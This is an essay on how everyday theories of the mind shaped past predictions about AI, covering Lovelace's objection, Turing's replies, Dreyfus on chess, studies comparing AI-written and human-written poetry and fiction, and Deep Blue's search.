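# How folk theories of human cognition distorted past forecasts of what AI could do

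## What was predicted, and how to judge the predictions

Since before computers existed, people have tried to forecast which kinds of human work machines would take over. Before 2020, many scholars, economists and business consultants broadly agreed that machines would calculate, look things up and carry out routine instructions, while people would keep the work that calls for creativity, intuition or conversation.

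The psychologist and computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider made a similar distinction in 1960. People would set the goals and frame the hypotheses, and computers would do "the routinizable work". Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many old forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), quotes the passage and notes that Licklider was cautious about how long this partnership would last. He expected perhaps 15 years, but said it might be 10 or 500. Others thought the division would be more permanent. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov (2017) told a TED audience that "machines have calculations; humans have understanding", and that only humans can dream.

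Three years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a large language model (LLM) from the company OpenAI. An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text. The paper reports a writing test and an arithmetic test. In the writing test, GPT-3 wrote an article of about 200 words for each of 25 headlines from a news site, and around 80 people in the United States tried to tell its articles from the human ones. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the arithmetic test, GPT-3 was given a few worked examples and then answered 2,000 random problems of each type. It got every two-digit addition right, 29.2% of two-digit multiplications (such as 24 times 42), and about one in ten five-digit additions and subtractions. Its mistakes included failing to carry the one.

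The common prediction was wrong about the order in which machines would gain these abilities. Anyone who held it would have expected a machine to do arithmetic long before it could write prose, but this system wrote fluent prose while its arithmetic was still unreliable. The progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 also surprised most experts, according to Planned Obsolescence, a publication about AI. The first half of the prediction, that machines will calculate, still holds, since a pocket calculator multiplies perfectly, and producing text that passes for a short news item does not amount to writing well.

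*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces this oddity to the standard way of training transformers, which does not push them to learn how digits far apart in a problem affect one another. As late as October 2026, *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) described multi-digit multiplication as "brittle even for frontier models". However, the evidence it cites for that remark dates from 2019 and 2025, and its own experiments use small networks that must answer without writing out their working.

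### Folk theories, taxonomies and capabilities

A *folk theory of cognition* is an everyday picture of the mind as a set of separate faculties, ranked by how hard or how distinctively human they feel. *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features* provides some evidence of what this picture contains. It used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which items people rate alike. Logical thought, decision making and knowledge formed one group. "Is not mechanical" and "does not act according to predefined rules" formed another, which the paper links to having a mind and emotions. This division is close to the common prediction that a machine may reason and know things, but that anything unscripted takes a mind. However, this is only one set of ratings, and it doesn't show how professional forecasters think.

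A *cognitive taxonomy* is any scheme, popular or scholarly, that sorts mental abilities or tasks into kinds. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and the later GPT-5 at 57% of the way to a well-educated adult. Sorting abilities to measure them is reasonable, but it is a mistake to read the list as a schedule, with the most human-seeming items at the end. Burnell and colleagues do not do this, and they allow that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems. They also leave out creativity, the faculty on which many older forecasters had rested their case, partly because they doubt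 that anyone can isolate it and score it objectively.

*Task capability* means a system's ability to perform a stated task to a stated standard, regardless of how it works internally. Burnell and colleagues also measure what a system accomplishes rather than how.

The main reason to suspect that scholars' taxonomies of the mind draw on the everyday picture is where psychological concepts come from. According to *Learning from history*, a concept commonly begins in lay theorizing, philosophy and introspection, and researchers then translate it into the language of systems, so that "attention" becomes an "attentional network". The new term sounds technical but may keep the old boundaries. In *Refocusing neuroscience*, Pessoa, Medina and Desfilis (2022) observe that the chapter headings of a modern neuroscience textbook are old and intuitive. Aristotle, for example, already asked whether a person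 can perceive two objects at once. They trace the split between emotion and cognition partly to a nineteenth-century habit of ranking reason above animal instinct, and they argue that the wiring of the vertebrate brain does not follow such divisions. The amygdala, often described as part of an "emotional brain", has connections with regions involved in perception, memory and action. *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* reports that misconceptions about memory, such as the belief that it works like a video camera, are widespread among the public, and that people trained in psychology also hold several misconceptions.

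Whether a scientific category was inherited from folk psychology still has to be shown case by case. Pessoa and colleagues call the standard mental terms "epistemically sterile", a much stronger claim than most of their field would accept. In *Cognitive Ontology*, the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi asks which scientific categories are "mere vestiges of folk psychology" and defends several, including episodic memory, as real kinds. Some familiar categories are also fairly recent. According to the history *Emotion*, the psychological category of emotion had existed for only a couple of generations when William James asked what an emotion is. Scientists also sometimes use a word very differently from how it is ordinarily used. *Neuroscience and everyday life* (2018) points out that "lying" in a brain-scanning experiment differs considerably from "lying" in court.

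The claim that folk theories of cognition distorted old forecasts is a hypothesis. It is better supported when forecasters justified their predictions by how hard or how human a task felt, and when their errors were concentrated on those tasks. Forecasts based on the machines of the day count against it. For example, an engineer in 1970 who doubted that computers would ever converse may have been relying on an accurate idea of how programmers wrote software rather than a theory of the mind.

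### From written rules to trained networks

In 1970 that mostly meant writing down what the computer should do, step by step. To sort a firm's incoming letters into complaints and orders, a programmer might write a rule: if the letter contains the word "refund", file it under complaints. When a customer writes to praise the refund policy, the programmer has to add an exception. Every unforeseen case needs another rule. The method does not work at all when people's knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that they cannot say how they do something, such as riding a bicycle.

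Machine learning replaces the rules with examples. The firm supplies ten thousand letters that clerks have already sorted. The program starts with arbitrary numerical settings and guesses where a letter belongs. It then compares its guess with the clerk's decision and adjusts the settings slightly so that its guess for that letter would be closer next time. After many rounds it sorts new letters well, although nobody has written a sorting rule. In a neural network the settings, or *weights*, are the strengths of connections between layers of simple units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that this approach has worked very well on tasks that people had considered difficult for hand-programmed systems.

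An LLM learns in the same way, except that ordinary text supplies the answers. The training program hides the next word of a sentence, has the network predict it, then reveals the word and adjusts the weights. (Strictly, the unit is a *token*, a word or a piece of one.) Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text in a stage called *pre-training*, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To write, the finished network predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers don't need to train it separately in particular skills. OpenAI gave GPT-3 no separate objective for translation, and 93% of the words in its training data were English. Given a few examples, it still translated into English better than earlier systems that had learned without matched pairs of sentences.

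Two further kinds of training usually follow. In the first, people compare or rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In the second, the model works on problems such as sums with known results or code that must run correctly, and is rewarded when an automatic checking procedure, called a *verifier*, accepts its answer. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The gains have been largest on tasks where answers are easy to check, which include many mathematics problems but not writing a poem. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

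The old forecast that "no machine will do this, because nobody can write down the rules" makes sense for the letter sorter with hand-written rules, but it doesn't apply to the trained one.

### Recording and scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a record of the exact claim, its date, its conditions, and what would count as success.

The exact wording matters because famous predictions change as people repeat them. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Later writers have quoted this as a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser's 2016 study quotes the surrounding paragraph, in which Simon expects people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder,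 as making the even bolder prediction that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

Standards of success cause at least as much trouble. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear from the forecast whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, so a later reader can choose whether the forecast succeeded by choosing the standard. A fair judge uses the standard the forecaster stated or plainly had in mind, and does not raise it after a machine has met it or lower it to make a forecast fail.

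Sometimes a testable claim has to be inferred from an argument that never states one. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat claims of impossibility as predictions, since anyone who believes them expects a different future. Their example is the philosopher J.R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because of Gödel's theorem, a result about statements that a formal system cannot prove. The argument sets no limit on what a machine can do in practice. They draw a much weaker prediction from it, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. They also warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim and understating one's own in a debate, and this warning applies to anyone collecting other people's mistakes.

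Once the record is complete, a forecast gets one of four verdicts. For example, a 1980 forecast that no computer would produce a printable translation of a newspaper page before 2010 would be *right* if no computer did so and *wrong* if one did. If the forecast said only that no computer would manage this as long as linguists had to write every rule of grammar by hand, it would be *right under its own condition* if hand-written systems never reached the standard, whatever trained networks did later. It would be wrong if a hand-written system did reach it. A forecast that computers would never truly grasp what they translate is *impossible to score* until someone says what a computer that grasped the text would do differently. A testable "never" with no date attached can at most be called right so far, because a later system could still prove it wrong.

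The last example also shows why we should judge claims about output separately from claims about understanding or feeling. A program that writes a good letter of condolence refutes the forecast that no program could write one, but the letter doesn't show whether anything in the machine feels sorry. Facts about training don't settle that either. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that describing an LLM as a next-word predictor has little bearing on whether psychological descriptions also apply to it. So Kasparov may be right that humans have understanding and machines do not, but GPT-3's news articles count against the separate claim that fluent writing requires understanding.

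Capability also differs from use at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often perform impressively on tests but less well in real conditions. Employers also have to consider costs, customers and laws. A forecast that machines *could* do a job needs evidence from tests of the job's tasks, while a forecast that they *will replace* the people who do it needs evidence about employment. Test results also depend on what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is awkwardly like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Under that rule, GPT-3 with a calculator attached would have passed the multiplication test.

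Where forecasters gave probabilities, a finer measure is available. The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a machine will pass an arithmetic test by a certain date and a 20% chance that it will pass a writing test, and it passes both. The first forecast contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.325. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% both times would have done better, with 0.25, because one confident mistake adds so much to the average. Most of the older predictions came with no probabilities, so we can judge them only by the four verdicts.

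Eight well-known cases can show how particular forecasters came to be wrong, but not how often forecasters are wrong or whether the pessimists did worse than the enthusiasts. People remember a prediction that machines will never do something largely because a machine later did it. They forget the dull, correct forecasts from the same year, along with many errors in the opposite direction, such as Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser complains in his 2019 article that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes that are just as selective, with believers listing the predictions that came true and skeptics listing the failures.

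## Creativity: from Lovelace's objection to poems written by language models

The earliest of the eight cases dates from 1843. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace had translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added long notes of her own. In Note G, the last of these *Notes by the Translator*, she warned readers against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate a new truth.

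In Note A, Lovelace had already suggested that the engine might work on things other than numbers. If someone could express the relations between sounds in harmony and composition in a suitable form, it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any complexity. Most people today would call composing music creative, yet Lovelace saw no conflict between the two notes. Presumably she would have credited the music to whoever worked out the rules and put them on the engine's punched cards. She even allowed for results nobody foresaw. In Note F she imagined people inventing arbitrary mathematical laws and running the engine on them, which would produce numbers they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She expected little from this beyond amusement.

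Lovelace distinguished execution from origination. She counted everything the engine does as execution, however intricate or unexpected the result, because a person has specified the operations. Her claim is therefore about where novelty comes from, and it leaves open how good or new the output might be. She based it on how the machine worked, with cards directing each operation, and relied little on an everyday theory of the mind.

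### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's replies

A century later, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made a different demand. In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons, Jefferson (1949) refused to agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by "the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. Because these conditions concerned what happened inside the machine, a sonnet as good as Shakespeare's would not have been enough to meet them.

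Alan Turing, who worked at the same university as Jefferson, answered him in *The Times* within two days. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes his reply: "I do not think you can even draw the line about sonnets". Turing added that another machine would appreciate a machine's sonnet better than a person would.

Turing (1950) replied at greater length the following year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He argued that Jefferson's demand, taken strictly, leads to solipsism, since the only way to be certain that something else thinks is to be that thing. People avoid this problem with one another by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing proposed an oral examination instead. An examiner asks the machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet, and the machine answers that the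 line wouldn't scan. Turing thought that if the machine could keep this up, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as an easy contrivance. Unlike Jefferson's own test, the examination can be carried out, but it assesses the machine's performance rather than whether it feels anything.

Turing wrote that the evidence Lovelace had gave her no reason to think the engine could originate anything, but that this did not show that no machine could. He had less patience with a stronger version of her objection, that a machine can "never do anything really new". He replied that a person's original work may be only "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", and that machines often surprised him because people do not see all the consequences of what they set up. He expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, and he admitted that this would lead back to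 the argument about consciousness.

Turing's best answer to Lovelace comes near the end of the paper. He compares her machine to a piano string that sounds when struck and then falls quiet, because it responds to an idea a person gives it and then stops. He asks whether a machine could instead resemble those few human minds in which one idea sets off a whole theory. He proposes building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it, so Turing writes that the view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do "appears strange".

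This is a fair description of an LLM, which can imitate Emily Dickinson although its developers never wrote rules for doing so. It is harder to say whether the model originates anything, because it learned from human writing and so, in Turing's terms, people planted the seed.

### How a remark about one engine became a forecast

Gonçalves traces the revival of Lovelace's remark to the physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree. In a 1946 letter to *The Times*, Hartree objected to the phrase "electronic brain" and insisted that the new machines did only what their operators instructed. In a 1949 book, he supported this point by quoting Lovelace, applying her comment on Babbage's design to electronic computers. But he also wrote, in a passage that Turing quotes, that equipment able to "think for itself" might be possible, and he called the question exciting.

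Turing then gave the remark its lasting name, "Lady Lovelace's Objection", and listed the claim that a machine can never do anything new as a variant of it. Later writers have often attributed the variant to her. *Can I say, now machines can think?* says she argued that machines lack the capacity for originality and creativity, and *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) summarises the objection as the view that machines "do not create anything new". *Defining Computer Art* (2020) stays closer to the *Notes*, recording that she accepted that a machine could arrange music but denied that it could originate anything.

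By the time LLMs arrived, economists had counted creativity among the bottlenecks to automation, and researchers had predicted when a machine would write a bestseller. Some critics forecast that LLMs would never produce high-quality poetry, even if they equaled people at other kinds of text, because poetry depends on creativity and meaning. Porter and Machery (2024) cite this argument in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*.

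Lovelace based her objection on how a punched-card machine worked, but the critics who argued about poetry hardly mentioned the machine. They reasoned from what poetry seems to require of a mind, as one would expect if a folk theory of cognition were shaping their forecasts. Turing had a more mundane explanation for such claims. He thought people generalised from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, repetitive and built for a single purpose. He also suspected that people like to believe in human superiority, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking more highly than others do.

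### What a test of creativity would measure

The philosopher Margaret Boden, who began writing about creativity and computers in the 1970s, drew two distinctions that make the forecast easier to test. The first is between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new to history. A child who works out unaided that adding successive odd numbers gives the square numbers has had an idea that is new only to the child. Boden also distinguished three ways of arriving at something new. A poet who compares a marriage to a tax audit is combining familiar ideas, and one who writes another sonnet is exploring an existing form. The first poets to abandon regular metre transformed the rules themselves, which allowed poems that the old rules had excluded.

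Most experiments with LLMs ask for a poem in a given poet's style or a story about a given subject, so they measure exploration, with some combination. A request for a poem in the style of Chaucer discourages transformation. These experiments also don't establish that a result is new to history, which would require searching everything written earlier. Even "new to the maker" is hard to apply when the maker has trained on much of what people have written.

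At a seminar in Manchester in October 1949, which Turing and Jefferson both attended, one speaker suggested a much harder test. According to the minutes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the speaker thought the interesting question was whether a machine could produce Gödel's original paper, because that seemed to need "an original set of syntheses".

### Blind comparisons of poems and stories

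Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the styles of ten English-language poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five it produced for each. Then they showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five real and five generated. The readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and were more likely to judge a generated poem human-written than a real one. In a second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities. The generated poems scored higher on every quality except originality, on which the two sets of poems did not differ significantly.

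These readers were not experts, and about 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that they preferred the generated poems because those were easier to follow, and mistook the difficulty of the real ones for a machine's incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the same generated poems in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Readers' inability to tell generated poems from real ones counts against the forecast that machine poetry would be recognisably inferior, but it doesn't show that the generated poems are good.

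The ratings also partly reflect the folk theory. People who believed an AI had written a poem rated its overall quality about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who believed a human had written it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalysed the answers of the 230 readers who were told nothing about authorship and rated each poem before guessing its source. It concludes that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. If readers treat quality as evidence of a human author, they can admire a machine's poems and still believe that machines cannot write good ones.

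Smaller poetry tests support the same conclusion but are weak evidence. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates labelled human poems as human 54% of the time and machine poems as human 52% of the time. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 judges with some knowledge of poetry were right in 44.69% of 320 judgments. However, three-quarters of those judgments concerned AI poems, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75%. The paper concludes that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets, but a test with 16 judges is far too small to establish that.

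The results for fiction are similar. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people who did not know the source rated human and LLM stories on 11 dimensions of creativity. They found a significant difference on only two, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the LLM. (An LLM acting as judge strongly favoured the machine's stories, so it was no substitute for human readers.)

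The newspaper report *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (新京报, 2026) describes a larger study from Villanova University in which 1,682 readers judged three human stories and three versions that an AI had generated from them. According to *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), readers rated the AI's versions as better and more engaging, especially when they wrongly believed a human had written them.

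Trained readers are harder to please, at least at first. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models received the same brief, which described the content of a passage by one of 50 celebrated authors, supplied samples of that author's prose, and asked for up to 450 words in the same style. The writers then judged pairs of excerpts, never including their own, without knowing which was the machine's. They preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*).

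The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The experts now preferred the machine's excerpt 62% of the time. General readers had already leaned towards the machine on writing quality, and after fine-tuning they favoured it by a wider margin than the experts did. Fine-tuning removed habits such as overusing clichés, and a program that had detected 97% of the earlier AI excerpts detected 3% of the new ones. The median cost was $81 per author.

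Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of their preferred excerpts AI had written. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some came to see the purpose of writing as lying in process and intention rather than aesthetic quality, a view close to Jefferson's position that what causes a poem matters more than the poem itself.

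### Ideas and their execution

In Lovelace's terms, several of these experiments test execution more than origination, because a person had already supplied the events. Chakrabarty and colleagues told the models what happened in each passage, and the AI in the Villanova study started from finished human stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that choosing words, syntax and voice under such constraints also takes originality. That is reasonable for literature, where much of the novelty is in the wording, but it leaves open whether a model can find a subject worth writing about.

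Some psychological tests try to measure only how well people produce ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten words that are as unrelated to one another as possible, and a program scores the distances between their meanings. In 2024 Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared LLMs with 100,000 people on this task. GPT-4 beat the human average, but the average for the more creative half of the participants was higher than every model's score. The task doesn't test whether anyone would want the ideas a person or model produces, so a high score is evidence of a capacity for unusual combinations and little else.

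Research proposals make a better test, because someone can try them out. In 2024 Si, Yang and Hashimoto had specialists in language processing write research ideas. Other specialists reviewed these blind alongside ideas from an LLM, and rated the LLM's ideas as more novel. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers saw the completed projects, scores for the LLM's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones, and the LLM's earlier advantage disappeared. Reviewers had evidently overrated the LLM's ideas when they had only the proposals to read. The LLM dates from 2024, and AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

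### Sameness and the best human work

Readers cannot judge from one poem how varied a model's writing is. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that an LLM's stories repeat plot elements from one attempt to the next, whereas people rarely recreate one another's plots. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reviews similar work on English poetry, in which AI poems varied less than human ones in several respects, including meaning. *Creating a digital poet* selected its 18 machine poems partly to reduce near-duplicates. A model may therefore write a story that nobody has written before and still cover a much narrower range than a group of human writers would.

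Comparisons with the best human work have also favoured people. In a 2024 study by Chakrabarty and others (summarised in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*), professional writers applied a set of creativity tests to short stories. LLM stories passed a tenth to a third as many tests as stories by successful authors. *Fabula* (2026) reports that writers criticise LLM prose for repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral. It adds that newer models seem to be improving.

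*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) took ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. Readers who didn't know the source found GPT-4o's stories more kitschy, even when they liked them better. This helps reconcile the contrary findings with the blind comparisons, since a story can please most readers and still be worse by the standards of people who read a lot.

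### Verdicts on each reading

Lovelace was right that a machine like the Analytical Engine, which only follows operations people have specified, originates nothing in her sense, but an LLM is a different kind of machine. Her suggestion that a machine might compose music has also held up. In 1957 a computer at the University of Illinois completed a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, partly by following rules of counterpoint that its programmers had encoded.

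The claim that no machine can originate anything cannot be judged right or wrong until its defender says what would count as originating. The fact that a model's poem draws on its training text is not enough to show that the poem is unoriginal, because human poets also draw on what they have read.

Jefferson's demand is impossible to score for another reason. Machines now write sonnets, but there is no agreed way to tell whether felt emotion caused any of them.

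The forecast about output is wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote poems that ordinary readers mistook for human work and rated more highly than poems by Shakespeare and Dickinson. By 2025 trained readers also preferred a fine-tuned model's writing, though only for short passages in an established author's style. The broader claim that a machine can never do anything really new is also wrong if proving a new theorem counts as doing something new.

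A narrower forecast, that no machine will equal the best human writing, has been right so far, but the evidence for it is thin. The studies that found a gap tested models from 2023 and 2024 on short fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not compare their fine-tuned model's writing with the celebrated authors' own, because judges might have recognised the original passages.

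## Intuition in chess and Go

Herbert Simon erred in the opposite direction, by expecting success too early. On 14 November 1957, in a talk at a banquet of operations researchers, he predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs.

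The chess forecast was wrong by thirty years, and the evidence for it had always been thin. Allen Newell, Simon's co-author, had written in 1955 that the mechanisms proposed for chess were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. In 1958 Newell, Simon and J.C. Shaw described a chess program they had not finished debugging. A ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. An acquaintance quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalls laughing at the forecast, "because I knew too much about chess".

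Simon also believed that masters play by using *heuristics*, rules of thumb that reduce the number of moves worth examining. Researchers could discover these rules by asking players to think aloud, and then write them into a program. In 1961 he wrote that "intuition" and "judgment" were starting to become less mysterious as researchers came to understand heuristics.

### Dreyfus and the undefended rook

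The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver and so refused to believe they could not make gold.

Hubert Dreyfus reported that a ten-year-old had beaten one particular chess program, and wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Both statements were about programs that existed at the time. Later writers have exaggerated what he said. *MacHack Attack*, for example, says he claimed that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old.

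Dreyfus based his forecast on his account of how people play, which drew on one of Simon's transcripts. In it, a player thinking aloud notices that an enemy rook is undefended, then works through the consequences of pushing a pawn. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". He asked how the player had noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, and Dreyfus thought this too few to include a check of every piece and its possible defenders.

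Simon could reply that the player had done the checking unconsciously. But if unconscious counting is fast and accurate, Dreyfus asked, why does the player switch to slow, conscious counting after spotting the rook? And if it is inaccurate, what does the player gain by doing the same thing consciously? He concluded that cues from the whole board stay on the fringes of consciousness and make one area look promising or dangerous. This argument shows at most that noticing is a different process from counting, not that a computer cannot do it.

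Dreyfus also argued that a chess program would run into circular definitions. To compare positions, it would have to define terms such as "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on its defenders, the stage of the game and which side is attacking, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. The program would play crudely if the definition were simple and loop for ever if it were complete. In his view, people avoid this problem because they define danger only as precisely as each decision requires.

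Hubert Dreyfus put chess and Go in the same class, as games that call for "global intuition and detailed counting out", and thought digital computers could handle activities of this class only to a small extent. He was more cautious in his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, where he called how far heuristic programs could go with such games "an empirical question", although he considered the failure to produce a chess champion a bad sign.

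In 1967, between the report and the book, Dreyfus played Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack and lost. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, describes him as simply a beginner. His defeat didn't contradict what he had written about the programs of 1965, but it was awkward because he had also written that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

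### Two kinds of thinking

Dreyfus's forecast relied on a division between calculation and intuition that is much older than computers. He opened his report with a passage in which the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal contrasted the mathematical mind, which reasons from plain principles, with the perceptive mind, which sees a matter "at one glance" and judges it tacitly, without technical rules. Dreyfus used Pascal's names for the two minds to describe two of his four classes of intelligent activity. He also called the abilities he thought computers lacked "uniquely human". These choices are good evidence that an old picture of the mind shaped his forecast, although the poor record of early programs shaped it too.

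Psychologists have since developed a similar division, which Daniel Kahneman popularised in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. "System 1" is fast, automatic and effortless, while "System 2" is slow and deliberate. Spotting the rook would belong to System 1 and working through the pawn move to System 2. These theories describe people, and they imply a limit on machines only if we also assume that a machine can do only the kind of thinking people can spell out in steps. Kahneman also adopted Simon's later account of expert intuition, in which recognising a familiar pattern brings a good move to a master's mind. If that is right, intuition comes from experience with many examples, and a machine that learns from examples might acquire something with the same function.

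The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tied chess to the rest of the mind even more closely. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he speculated that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He suggested that a program that good would have general intelligence, and might answer an invitation to play by saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this seemed far-fetched even in 1979.

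### How Deep Blue won

On 11 May 1997, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*, IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. For each move it could make, Deep Blue considered Kasparov's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on for six or more steps. An *evaluation function* then scored each final position, based on features such as the pieces each side had left and the safety of the kings. Working backwards, the program assumed that it would always choose the move with the best score for itself and that Kasparov would choose the one worst for it. A move that won a queen but allowed checkmate two moves later therefore scored very badly. According to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), Deep Blue could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could evaluate a few dozen before he had to decide.

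Deep Blue's search avoided both of Dreyfus's problems. The program did not need to notice an undefended rook, because it examined the consequences of a vast number of moves, including attacks on the rook. It also needed only a fairly crude definition of danger, since the search would usually find the loss of a threatened piece a few moves later.

Hofstadter's speculation was also wrong. Davis, writing after Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996, pointed out that Deep Blue could not discuss poetry or even answer the question "What is checkmate?" He thought the match showed that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where the program was weak and exploited it. A year later, this ability was no longer enough to win. Davis had allowed for that possibility, but maintained that a reasoner who can abstract would still have far greater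 creative powers than one who cannot. That may be true, but it is a different claim from Hofstadter's, and chess results cannot settle it.

Simon, Dreyfus and Hofstadter all assumed that a champion program would have to think like a human champion in some important respect. Simon expected researchers to copy the master's rules of thumb, and Dreyfus doubted that such rules existed. Dreyfus even observed in a footnote that non-heuristic programs had done at least as well as heuristic ones wherever the two had been compared, which suggested that copying might be unnecessary. But he believed that the number of possible continuations in chess grew too quickly for counting them out to succeed, and he didn't foresee how well this approach would work with faster machines and better search methods.

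### Why Go needed learned judgement

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves to choose from, and a Go player about 250. Looking six steps ahead without any shortcuts therefore means examining very different numbers of positions:

$$35^6 \approx 1.8 \times 10^9 \qquad\qquad 250^6 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{14}$$

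At Deep Blue's top speed, the chess search would take about six seconds and the Go search more than eight days. Programs can safely skip many continuations in both games, but the Go search remains far larger. An evaluation function is also much harder to write for Go. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and the value of a group depends on the stones around it and sometimes on others across the board.

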